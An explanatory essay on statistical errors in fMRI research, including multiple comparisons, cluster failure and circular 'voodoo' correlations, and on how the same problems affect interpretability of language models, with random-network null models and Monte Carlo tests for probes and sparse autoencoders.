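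Bennett and colleagues checked 490 papers published in five journals in 2008 and found that 347 of them, or 71%, corrected for multiple tests. The share ranged from 60% to 75% across the journals. Correction was less common at one conference poster session, where only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected their results.

The practice later became much rarer. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) found uncorrected main results in 4.4% of 388 papers from 2017. Three earlier surveys, covering papers from 2007 to 2012, had found 41%, 19% and 6%. The two lower figures came from leading journals, which may explain some of the spread. It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the salmon study, because journals also issued guidelines on thresholds.

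A paper that doesn't correct for multiple tests may still be right, because a strong effect would have survived the correction. Correcting also does not prevent other errors, such as circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to select voxels and to measure the effect in them.

### When the correction itself fails

By the 2010s, most fMRI papers corrected for multiple tests by looking at clusters of voxels. Researchers first applied a fairly lenient p-value threshold to each voxel, such as 0.01 or 0.001, then kept only the clusters larger than noise would be likely to produce. The standard software calculated this minimum size with formulas that assumed a particular pattern of similarity between nearby voxels.

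Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, checked the formulas against real scans. They used scans of 499 healthy people at rest, made up the timings of a task, and analysed the data as if the people had been doing it. They ran 3 million analyses of randomly chosen groups with the three main software packages. Since nobody had done the task, any cluster was a false positive. With the correction set at 5%, about 5% of analyses should have found at least one.

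With the 0.01 threshold, the rate could reach 50% or more, according to Nichols's summary in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post on the blog of his research group, NISOx. With the 0.001 threshold, it was much lower, though still almost always above 5%. Tests of individual voxels were, if anything, too strict. Large clusters appear by chance more often than the formulas predict because noise in real scans stays correlated over longer distances than the formulas assumed, and its smoothness varies across the brain. The team also tried an informal rule of the kind Bennett had criticised, a threshold of 0.001 with a minimum cluster of 80 cubic millimetres. Stanford's *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015), which discusses an early version of the paper, gives error rates of up to 90% for this rule.

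A permutation test did better because it relies on fewer assumptions. To compare two groups of people, researchers shuffle the group labels thousands of times, repeat the analysis after each shuffle and record the largest cluster. They treat a cluster in the real comparison as significant only if it is larger than nearly all of the recorded clusters. This kept the error rate close to 5% for comparisons between two groups, though not always for tests on a single group. Interpretability researchers can apply the same idea by running their methods on randomised networks.

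Some critics objected that the clusters might reflect something real, because people at rest are still thinking and everyone had the same made-up timings. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols gave each person different timings in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), and the error rates did not fall. They attributed the permutation test's remaining errors to artefacts such as signals from large veins, and removed these errors by cleaning the data and testing for changes in both directions.

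### The claim about 40,000 studies

The 2016 paper originally said that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was roughly the entire literature. News reports then suggested that a software bug could have invalidated 15 years of brain research. Nichols wrote that he regretted the number. The journal first declined the team's request for a correction because the change concerned interpretation rather than fact, but published one that summer. The sentence now refers to "a number of" studies and to weakly significant results.

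Nichols also roughly estimated how many papers had used the worst setting. He started with 40,000 papers and assumed that 80% contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser. That comes to about 3,500 papers. By the same reasoning, about 13,000 had used no correction. The 2018 paper revised the first estimate to about 2,500 out of 23,000, or roughly one in ten. Many of these papers' findings could still be correct, particularly those based on large clusters with very low p-values.

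Brown and Behrmann (2017), in *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, wrote that the overstatement and the press coverage had cast doubt on fMRI as a technique. In an accompanying letter, Cox and colleagues, who maintain one of the three packages, objected that the paper had emphasised its highest error rate, 70%. Most rates were between 20% and 40% at the 0.01 threshold and between 5% and 15% at 0.001. The bug was in their package, and they found it had raised the error rate by no more than about five percentage points. Their objection to the emphasis is fair, but 20% to 40% is still four to eight times the intended 5%.

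In *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) replied that the formulas fail only when the first threshold is too lenient, and that this was already well known. If it was well known, many researchers ignored it, because of the 270 papers in Yeung's 2017 sample that used clusters, 121 had a threshold looser than 0.001 and another 21 did not report one.

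### Seventy teams with the same data

A correction for multiple tests accounts for the tests within one analysis, but not for the other analyses that researchers could have chosen. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues examined how much these choices matter by giving 70 teams the same brain scans. The scans were of 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles with equal chances of winning one sum and losing another. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, stated in advance, about activity in particular brain regions. The teams used their normal methods, corrected for multiple tests across the whole brain, and answered yes or no to each hypothesis.

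No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 59 of the 70 teams reported a significant result, while for each of three others only 4 did. For each of the remaining five, between 15 and 26 teams did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% for an even split. Every hypothesis had support from at least four teams, so a researcher who chose an analysis after seeing the results could have found support for any of the nine. Interpretability researchers have similar freedom when they choose which layer, texts and type of probe to report.

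Researchers in the field expected more positive results than the teams reported. Before the results became public, they could bet on the share of teams that would report a significant result for each hypothesis. The average prediction was 60% among team members and 69% among outsiders, while the true average was under a third.

The teams agreed more closely before they applied a threshold. Each team had also submitted a map of the effect's strength at every voxel, and for each hypothesis most of these maps formed a group with similar patterns. Average correlations within those groups ranged from 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. *Go Figure* (2025) argues that people who cite the study have greatly underemphasised this agreement. Two teams with nearly the same map can give opposite answers if an effect is close to the threshold.

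When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found support for four of the nine hypotheses, although only one had been accepted by most teams. Some of the negative answers may have missed real effects. However, *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) notes that this kind of comparison assumes every analysis is correct. At least four of the 70 teams had used models that did not separate the effect of a gamble's possible gain from general task activity, and for two of the hypotheses their maps showed roughly the reverse of the majority's pattern.

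## Voodoo correlations and the reuse of data

Correcting for multiple tests limits how many false findings a search produces but does not stop researchers from overstating the findings that remain. A dispute over this problem broke out in 2009 with *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, by Vul, Harris and colleagues. The paper had circulated online for months under its original title, "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience".

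It dealt with studies of differences between people, in which researchers scan each person during a task, measure a trait or feeling with a questionnaire, and calculate how closely brain activity and questionnaire scores correlate across people. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. In one study, 13 people experienced social rejection in a game, and their reported distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. In another, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with a brain response to angry speech. If that figure were right, the response would account for 92% of the variation in proneness to anxiety.

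### The ceiling on a correlation

Vul and colleagues doubted these figures because of measurement error. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. Researchers estimate it by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results.

Suppose that each scan result and each questionnaire score is a true value plus random error. The errors in the scan are unrelated to the errors in the questionnaire, so on average they don't change how far the two measures vary together (their covariance). They do make each measure more spread out. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two spreads, so error pulls it towards zero:

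expected r = true r × √(reliability of scan × reliability of questionnaire).

From earlier research, Vul and colleagues estimated that questionnaires of this kind seldom have reliabilities above 0.8, and fMRI measures seldom above 0.7. Even if activity in one region determined a trait completely, the expected correlation would be

1 × √(0.8 × 0.7) = √0.56 ≈ 0.75.

The paper gives this as 0.74. In 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between them, Vul and colleagues found many that were higher.

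### What the survey of authors found

The articles described their methods too briefly to explain the high figures, so Vul and colleagues emailed the authors and got answers about 53 of the 55 articles. In 28 of these studies, the researchers had correlated the trait with each voxel separately, selected voxels with high correlations, and then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

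Vul and colleagues called this the nonindependence error. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called it double dipping, which means using the same data both to select something and to analyse it, when the selection itself favours a particular result. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and couldn't tell whether another 20 contained one. The distortion may be small or may not affect a paper's main claim, so they did not conclude that all these papers were wrong.

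As a parody, Vul and colleagues offered to sell readers a list of stocks whose daily changes correlated at −0.87 with the temperature at a weather station in Alaska. They had compared the temperature with 3,315 stocks over ten days and averaged the correlations that passed a high threshold. With so many stocks and so few days, some were bound to correlate strongly by chance, and those correlations would not help a buyer predict the stocks' changes the following week.

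### How selection produces a high correlation

Suppose that researchers scan 16 people and keep the voxels with p-values below 0.001. For n people, the p-value depends on

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

With 16 people, t has to be at least 4.14 in either direction, which requires a correlation of

4.14 / √(4.14² + 14) ≈ 0.74.

Every voxel that passes therefore shows a correlation of at least 0.74, positive or negative, even if its true correlation is zero. In 50,000 independent voxels of pure noise, about 25 would pass with a positive correlation, and their correlations would average about 0.78.

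Researchers who averaged the activity of those 25 voxels before correlating it with the trait would get a correlation of about 0.99. Averaging cancels the noise that differs between the voxels and keeps their shared chance resemblance to the trait. The increase would be smaller in a real brain, because neighbouring voxels share some of their noise. A scatterplot would also look reassuring, because voxels whose noise didn't fit the pattern would not have been selected.

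Selection can also create a false contrast between groups. One of the surveyed studies reported that activity in the insula, a region deep in the brain, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In another region the figures were 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women. Vul and colleagues pointed out that random data could have produced the same pattern.

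### Why a stricter threshold doesn't help and new data do

Correcting for multiple tests makes the voxels that pass more likely to have some real correlation with the trait. But it also raises the threshold, which exaggerates the size of the correlation even more. The table shows the smallest correlation that can pass, with and without a Bonferroni correction for 50,000 voxels.

| People scanned | Smallest r at p < 0.001 | Smallest r after correction |
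|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

If a voxel's true correlation is 0.5, a corrected search with 16 people will detect the voxel only when chance has raised the measured correlation to at least 0.91.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found a similar distortion in simulated scans of a region that really was active. The region responded equally to two conditions, A and B, and not at all to a third, D. They selected voxels with more activity in A than in D, correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in those voxels. Using a test with a 5% error rate, they found a difference between A and B in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their response to A.

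The remedy is to select voxels with one set of data and measure the correlation with another. Let a voxel's correlation be ρ + e₁ in the first half of the data and ρ + e₂ in the second, where ρ is the value the measurements would give on average and e₁ and e₂ are chance errors. Choosing voxels with high correlations in the first half favours those with a high e₁. If the errors are independent, e₂ still averages zero among the chosen voxels, so the second half gives an unbiased estimate of ρ. Researchers who run a single test on the second half also don't need to correct for the thousands of voxels they searched in the first.

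The errors are independent only if the two parts of the data don't share the same chance variation. Vul and colleagues first suggested dividing each person's scans into two halves. That removes the effect of scanner noise, but both halves still share any chance peculiarities of the 16 people. To learn about people in general, researchers need to select voxels using data from some people and test those voxels using data from others.

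*Is political ideology correlated with brain structure* shows how splitting a dataset can reveal that a correlation does not replicate. The researchers searched half of their data for brain areas whose volume correlated with people's political views. They found a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex, and preregistered it as a hypothesis before analysing the other half, where the correlation did not appear.

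### The defence of whole-brain searches

In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the criticised studies, including the one on social rejection, which Lieberman had co-authored. They argued mainly that the researchers had run one valid test, a search of the whole brain for correlations that differed reliably from zero, rather than testing the same correlation twice. On their account, the correlation values reported in the studies only described what the search had found.

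In an interview with Lehrer, *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, Lieberman compared this to asking which colleges give higher grades in psychology than in sociology. It is fine to list the colleges where the difference is significant, as long as nobody presents them as typical of all colleges. He said the brain studies were meant to find where an effect occurred, not to estimate its exact size.

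Critics also challenged the paper's ceiling of 0.74. Lieberman objected that it came from average reliabilities, and that his own study had used a more reliable questionnaire. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, added that the ceiling applies to the correlation in a whole population. In a sample of 25 people, a true correlation of 0.7 could well show up as 0.9.

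Lieberman and his co-authors also rejected noise as the explanation for the results. Vul and colleagues had simulated studies of 10 people, but the studies in their survey averaged 18, and noise rarely produces a correlation of 0.8 with that many. Chance findings should also be scattered around the brain, but several studies of pain and rejection had results in the same part of the anterior cingulate. Lieberman's group used the survey's own figures to estimate the bias at only about 0.12. A critic quoted by The Psychologist said that Vul's paper had left out around 50 correlations, almost all of which weakened its case.

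### How the critics answered

In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues conceded that they had been wrong to call any particular correlation impossible, because the ceiling limits only the expected value. They also conceded that the online version had omitted 54 correlations. They added all but 35, which came from one exploratory analysis that they considered irrelevant. Even counting those 35, circular analyses had produced 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74. The studies that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 people, and none had more than 16.

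Vul and colleagues did not accept 0.12 as the size of the inflation. It is the difference between the average circular correlation and the average independent one, and the independent ones were probably too high as well, because journals mostly publish significant results. The inflation also varies from study to study with the threshold, the noise and the number of people. To measure it, researchers have to reanalyse a study's data without the circular step, and Vul and colleagues knew of only one team that had done so. That team, Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford, found that a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, which cuts the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%.

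Vul and colleagues also showed that researchers had treated the printed correlations as estimates of the strength of a relationship, not only as descriptions. In 2005, Lieberman and two co-authors compared a circular brain correlation with an ordinary one from a questionnaire. They concluded that brain activity accounted for 74% of the variation in people's accuracy at sensing their own bodies, nearly five times the questionnaire's 16%. That comparison makes sense only if both figures are such estimates.

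Lieberman's defence therefore works for the claim that a correlation exists, but not for claims about how strong it is. The statisticians Lindquist and Gelman came to much the same view in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*. They found his account of the one-step procedure compelling, but thought the procedure would still leave the reported correlations "radically inflated". They proposed using a multilevel model instead of splitting the data. The model estimates all the voxels together and pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly where the data are noisiest. This uses all the data for every estimate, but the model has to describe how the voxels are related, which is difficult.

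Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, thought that Vul and colleagues had underestimated the inflation and that its main cause was small samples combined with strict thresholds. He imagined researchers who choose ten brain regions in advance, scan 20 people, and test each region at a significance threshold of 0.005. If the true correlation in every region is 0.4, each region has a 13% chance of passing, and the regions that pass show an average correlation of 0.69.

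Two real studies fit this account. The first, with 14 people, found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84 for a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate, while a follow-up with 53 people found −0.28. The two explanations are compatible, because in both cases researchers report a figure only if it is large. Vul and colleagues replied that searching a whole brain makes the problem worse, because it creates many more opportunities for large correlations to arise by chance.

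### Selection before the analysis begins

In *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere*, Fiedler (2011) argued that all experimental research selects for strong effects. Researchers choose stimuli they expect to work, run pilot tests, and compare extreme levels of a treatment. In a famous experiment, people judged that more English words begin with "k" than have it as their third letter, although the reverse is true. The researchers explained this error by saying that words are easier to recall by their first letter. When another team tried other letters, most did not produce the effect.

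Fiedler doubted that splitting the data is enough. Researchers could call the first half a pilot study, use it to find a measure that predicts the outcome, and confirm the prediction in the second half, but they would still have picked the measure because it worked.

This objection concerns how far a result generalizes. If a measure predicts the outcome in new data, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the estimate for that measure is unbiased. But the result doesn't show whether other measures the researchers could have chosen would also predict the outcome. For example, someone who finds the effect for "k" and repeats the experiment with new people has good evidence about "k" but very little about letters in general.

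### Circular analysis of language models

Interpretability researchers also search through many possibilities before reporting a result. They may choose the layer where a probe is most accurate, the feature that best separates two kinds of text, the prompt that brings out a behaviour most clearly, or the steering strength with the largest effect. They may also draw a boundary between layers after seeing the results, as happened in a paper on a possible "global workspace", or shared information hub, in Claude. These are reasonable ways to explore, but the analysis becomes circular when researchers measure the size of the effect on the same data they used to make the choice.

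Suppose a team tries ten steering strengths at each of 30 layers and tests all 300 settings on 50 yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that steering only changes answers at random, so the model is equally likely to answer yes or no in every setting. If the settings are independent, the one with the most yes answers will have about 35, or 70%. The team could easily mistake this for a real effect. On new questions, the same setting would produce 50% on average.

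Probes are even more likely to mislead researchers who test them on the texts used for training. A flat boundary in d dimensions can separate almost any d + 1 points, however they are labelled. GPT2-small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit random labels for 769 texts perfectly.

Interpretability researchers know this and test their probes on new texts. But a test set is no longer new if they have already used it to decide which activations to probe. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how much this can matter using a brain-imaging analysis that closely resembles probing. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team used all the data to select voxels that responded differently under different conditions, then trained a linear classifier on one half of the data and tested it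 on the other.

| Data and property decoded | Voxels selected with all the data | Voxels selected independently of the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans: which judgment the person was making | Above 90% | Chance (50%) |
| Real scans: type of object | Above 90% | About 75% |
| Random numbers: either property | Similar to the real scans | Chance (50%) |

The accuracy for the judgment came entirely from the selection. The result for the type of object was real but overstated, and nobody could have distinguished the two cases using the first column alone. Researchers would make the same mistake if they ranked a model's SAE features by how well they separated honest from deceptive answers, kept the top 20, and only then set aside some answers for testing. To avoid it, they can divide the answers into three parts before starting: one to train the probe, one to choose among layers or features,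 and one to use only once, to calculate the result they report.

The false contrast in the jealousy study can also arise in interpretability research. If researchers pick the features most active when one version of a model gives deceptive answers, then compare those features in a second version, the first will tend to show more activity even if the two don't differ. To avoid this bias, they need to make the comparison on fresh answers from both versions.

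Naming a feature from the texts that activate it most is circular if those texts are also the evidence for the name, because the name was chosen to fit them. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google examined neurons in the language model BERT using sentences from four collections of text. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one collection often had an obvious theme, but those in another collection could have a different one. A name based on one collection would then have failed on another.

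Held-out data are much easier to get in interpretability than in brain imaging, where every extra person needs time in a scanner. With 10,000 independent texts, a correlation of only 0.03 reaches a p-value of 0.001, so requiring that threshold hardly inflates the reported correlations. But texts from one template are not independent, and Fiedler's objection applies to them. In the sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues, a patch worked on every template review but failed on nearly half of the pairs of real reviews. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because real reviews are also more varied, but testing on new reviews from the same template could not have revealed the difference.

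A result can also hold up in new data but add nothing to what researchers already knew. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* calls the error behind such results circular analysis of knowledge, in which researchers test a new explanation against a comparison that leaves out known facts that already explain the result. The paper estimates that this error has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. Similarly, a feature that researchers name "sadness" could predict the mood of new texts well just because it responds to words such as "grief" and "tears". To show that it represents more than those words, researchers would have to compare its predictions with those from a simple word count.

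## Testing a method on networks with nothing to find

A finding can hold up on new texts and still reveal nothing about what a network has learned. Suppose a probe correctly labels the sentiment of film reviews it wasn't trained on. A probe on a network with random weights might do nearly as well, because the activations depend on the review's words even if the network has learned nothing. Testing on more reviews can't show whether the first probe's success depends on what its network learned, because the activations would depend on the words of those reviews too.

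Researchers can test a method on a null model, a comparison system that they know lacks the thing they claim to have found. They run the whole method on it, from the choice of layer to the final score, and compare the results with those from the trained network. The most common null model in interpretability is a network with the same architecture and random weights. If it scores as high as the trained network, the score is no evidence that training produced the thing claimed. In Mayo's terms, null models let researchers estimate how often a false claim would pass their test.

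### Saliency maps of random networks

An early example comes from research on saliency maps, the heatmaps that Leavitt and Morcos later criticised. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, until the whole network was random. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as its weights are replaced.

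Gradient maps, which show how strongly the network's score responds to a small change in each pixel, changed when the weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as it works back from the output to the image, looked the same even when every weight was random. The team also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not apply to new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had used its shape. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

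For some methods, the result depended on how the team compared the maps. With integrated gradients, which combines the gradient with the image itself, people could still make out a bird after several blocks of layers had become random. But the method also gives each pixel a positive or negative sign, depending on whether it counts for or against the answer. When the team included these signs in the comparison, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

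Passing this test is weak evidence that a map is right. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that a map of pure noise would pass with one of the best scores, because it never resembles the original map. They also defended some of the methods that failed. When they blurred parts of an image to see which parts mattered to the network's prediction, guided backpropagation matched the results better than the gradient did. Randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and anything the lower layers don't respond to remains irrelevant, so a correct map should keep some of its structure. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change in a partly random network, but it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation gave the same maps when every layer had been randomised.

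The choice of images also affects whether a method passes. When a picture contains a single object, the object's outline is a plausible map for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. It reports that guided backpropagation then passed, highlighting the relevant object for the trained network and giving a visibly different map for a random network.

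### The Monte Carlo test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses BERT, a language model from 2018, to demonstrate the problem for probes. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 film reviews from IMDb through it, and averaged the activations over each review. At each layer, they tested whether the reviews' sentiment correlated with the main directions in which the activations varied. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on reviews it had not been trained on.

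The correlations are a problem the salmon study already dealt with, and the researchers expect a correction for multiple tests to remove them. A correction can't remove a probe accuracy that really is above chance. For that, researchers need to compare the trained network with random ones instead of comparing it with guessing. The paper describes a general way to do so, known as a Monte Carlo test:

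1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out texts, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Create B null models, for instance by drawing new random weights B times.
3. Run the whole method on each null model, training a new probe each time, and calculate its score.
4. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the trained network's, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1).

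The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If the trained network were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.0099. If three of 100 null models matched the trained network's score, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04.

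A researcher who searches 12 layers and applies a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of 0.05/12 or less, which takes at least 239 null models. The researcher can use fewer by finding the best layer in every network, trained or random, and comparing only those scores. This comparison is fair because the search raises the null models' scores too.

The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 null models for each. The first task used 1,000 film reviews and the normal, trained BERT. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. The experiment therefore gave no good evidence of learning, though it would have looked like a clear success against a 50% baseline. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in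 the later layers, and a different way of summarising each review might have revealed a larger one.

In the second task, probes identified each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and that margin was much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always guessed the most common answer.

The third used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. An earlier study had treated success at this as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. This time the null models kept the trained word vectors and had random weights everywhere else. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained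 model's final layers clearly did better than those of the null models, so the result still supports the claim that the model learns something about geography, though much of that knowledge was already in its word vectors.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find anything intelligible in random networks. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of random network: the models as they were before training, versions with all the weights redrawn at random, and versions that kept only the trained word vectors. In a fourth comparison, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

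Language models described 100 features from each SAE, based on the texts that activated each feature most. They then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise comparison were close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored somewhat lower than the trained one. The scores therefore measured something, since they fell when words had no consistent vectors, but a high score did not show that a feature came from training.

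The features themselves were different, and most of those in random networks responded to a single token. One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and in the Marvel character's name "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Anyone who read only that description would have thought the random network had an abstract concept of authority.

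Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy. If p(i) is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token i in its top texts, the entropy is

−Σ p(i) log p(i),

which is zero for a feature that responds to one token and rises as the activation spreads over more of them. In trained networks entropy increased from layer to layer, while in random networks it stayed low. Random networks did have some features with high entropy, but the descriptions of these tended to fail. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. Entropy isn't a measure of meaning, since the noise comparison had the highest values of all, but in combination with the description score it separated the networks where the score alone did not.

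*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) uses another measure, how uneven the geometry of an SAE's dictionary is, to compare SAEs trained in the same way on a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, and on a random copy of it. The measure stayed near its floor in the random copy and was higher in the trained model at all ten layers tested. But with only one random copy (B = 1), the Monte Carlo test can't give a p-value below 0.5, however large the gap.

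### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A random network tests whether a finding depends on the model's training. Researchers can also leave the model alone and randomise part of the SAE, to test whether the finding depends on the features the SAE learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly with Google's trained model Gemma-2-2B. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. The team fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

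The table gives the results for one common type of SAE. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best feature for a concept, where guessing gives 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others, such as the language people speak there.

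| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Decoder kept near random | Decoder fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Descriptions also fitted their features almost as well when the decoder stayed near its random start (0.88) as when it was fully trained (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

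The probing result supports this best. An SAE with random directions came within 0.03 of a trained one, probably because it had over 73,000 features to choose from and some were bound to track any given concept. The rest of the evidence is more mixed. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, and the one that matched it at editing wasn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a learned direction, far more than chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions. With the decoder completely fixed, the editing score fell to 0.55. Across three sets of experiments on two models, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

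The team also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others, as in real text. Four types of SAE each reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, at least in artificial data whose features occur independently of one another.

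Artificial data also allow the opposite control, a system in which the thing claimed is certainly present. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests SAE benchmarks on SAEs with random weights and on a "perfect oracle" built from the true features. A benchmark that doesn't rank the oracle well above the random SAEs can't be measuring whether an SAE has found the right features.

### What a random network preserves

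The main objection to these comparisons is that a random network does contain something to find. A dead salmon has no information about the photographs in front of it, but a random transformer receives the text and passes much of it on. A probe result showing that sentiment is decodable from random BERT may therefore be correct.

Simple algebra supports the objection. Suppose every word w has a random vector v(w), and a researcher averages the vectors of all the words in a review. A linear probe with weights W then computes

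W · average = Σ (share of the review that is word w) × (W · v(w)).

This is a weighted word count. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and up to 768 random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent. The probe could therefore give up to 768 words any weights, such as a positive weight for "wonderful" and a negative one for "dull". Random layers distort the vectors, but the vectors still carry information about which words are in the text.

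Something similar holds for SAEs. Suppose activations x are a sum of a few features from a large set, so x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and D holds the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix R gives Rx = (RD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few features active, so an SAE could still recover them. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, and note an earlier study of chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Language may differ from chess because each of its concepts, like each of its words, appears in only a small share of texts, whereas a chess concept such as a fork need not be as rare.

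But the objection doesn't cover everything. Heap and colleagues also fed a small random network Gaussian noise, which has no underlying features to preserve. An SAE could represent the network's outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs did have such features. Random networks can therefore make data appear sparsely structured, as well as pass on sparse structure from their inputs, and the experiments don't settle which effect matters more in language models. The description of the "Stark" feature was wrong about the random network too.

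Where the objection holds, a positive result on a random network removes the support for the claim that the trained network learned to represent sentiment, because the same score would have appeared without learning. It doesn't refute the claim that a probe can read sentiment from a layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view of its part-of-speech results, saying that the layers that failed the test still contained the information but that much of it came from the words themselves. For claims about learning, the relevant figure is the trained network's advantage over the random ones. Studies that report only the advantage over guessing omit this figure.

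### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes something different, so researchers have to choose one that removes what their claim is about.

| Null model | What it leaves in place | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the texts | Did training contribute anything? |
| Random layers with trained word vectors | What training stored in the word vectors | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
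| One block of layers reinitialised | All the other blocks | Does the finding depend on this block? |
| Activations rotated at random | The distances and angles between activations | Does it depend on these particular neurons or directions? |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Could the method fit labels that are unrelated to the texts? |
| An early checkpoint | The first part of training | Did the network acquire this later in training? |

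An unsuitable null model can make a test too easy. Shuffling the labels would expose a probe that had only memorised its training texts, but the random BERT probe would pass, because the real labels do depend on the words. A random rotation usually makes no difference to a linear probe, because training can adjust the probe's weights to compensate. It is a much better test of claims about individual neurons, such as Cammarata's, because it produces random mixtures of neurons to compare those neurons with.

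Computing time also affects the choice. Researchers can shuffle labels or rotate stored activations with very little computing. Each new random network has to process all the texts, and SAEs need retraining for each null model. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE, so 20 null models would have taken about ten days.

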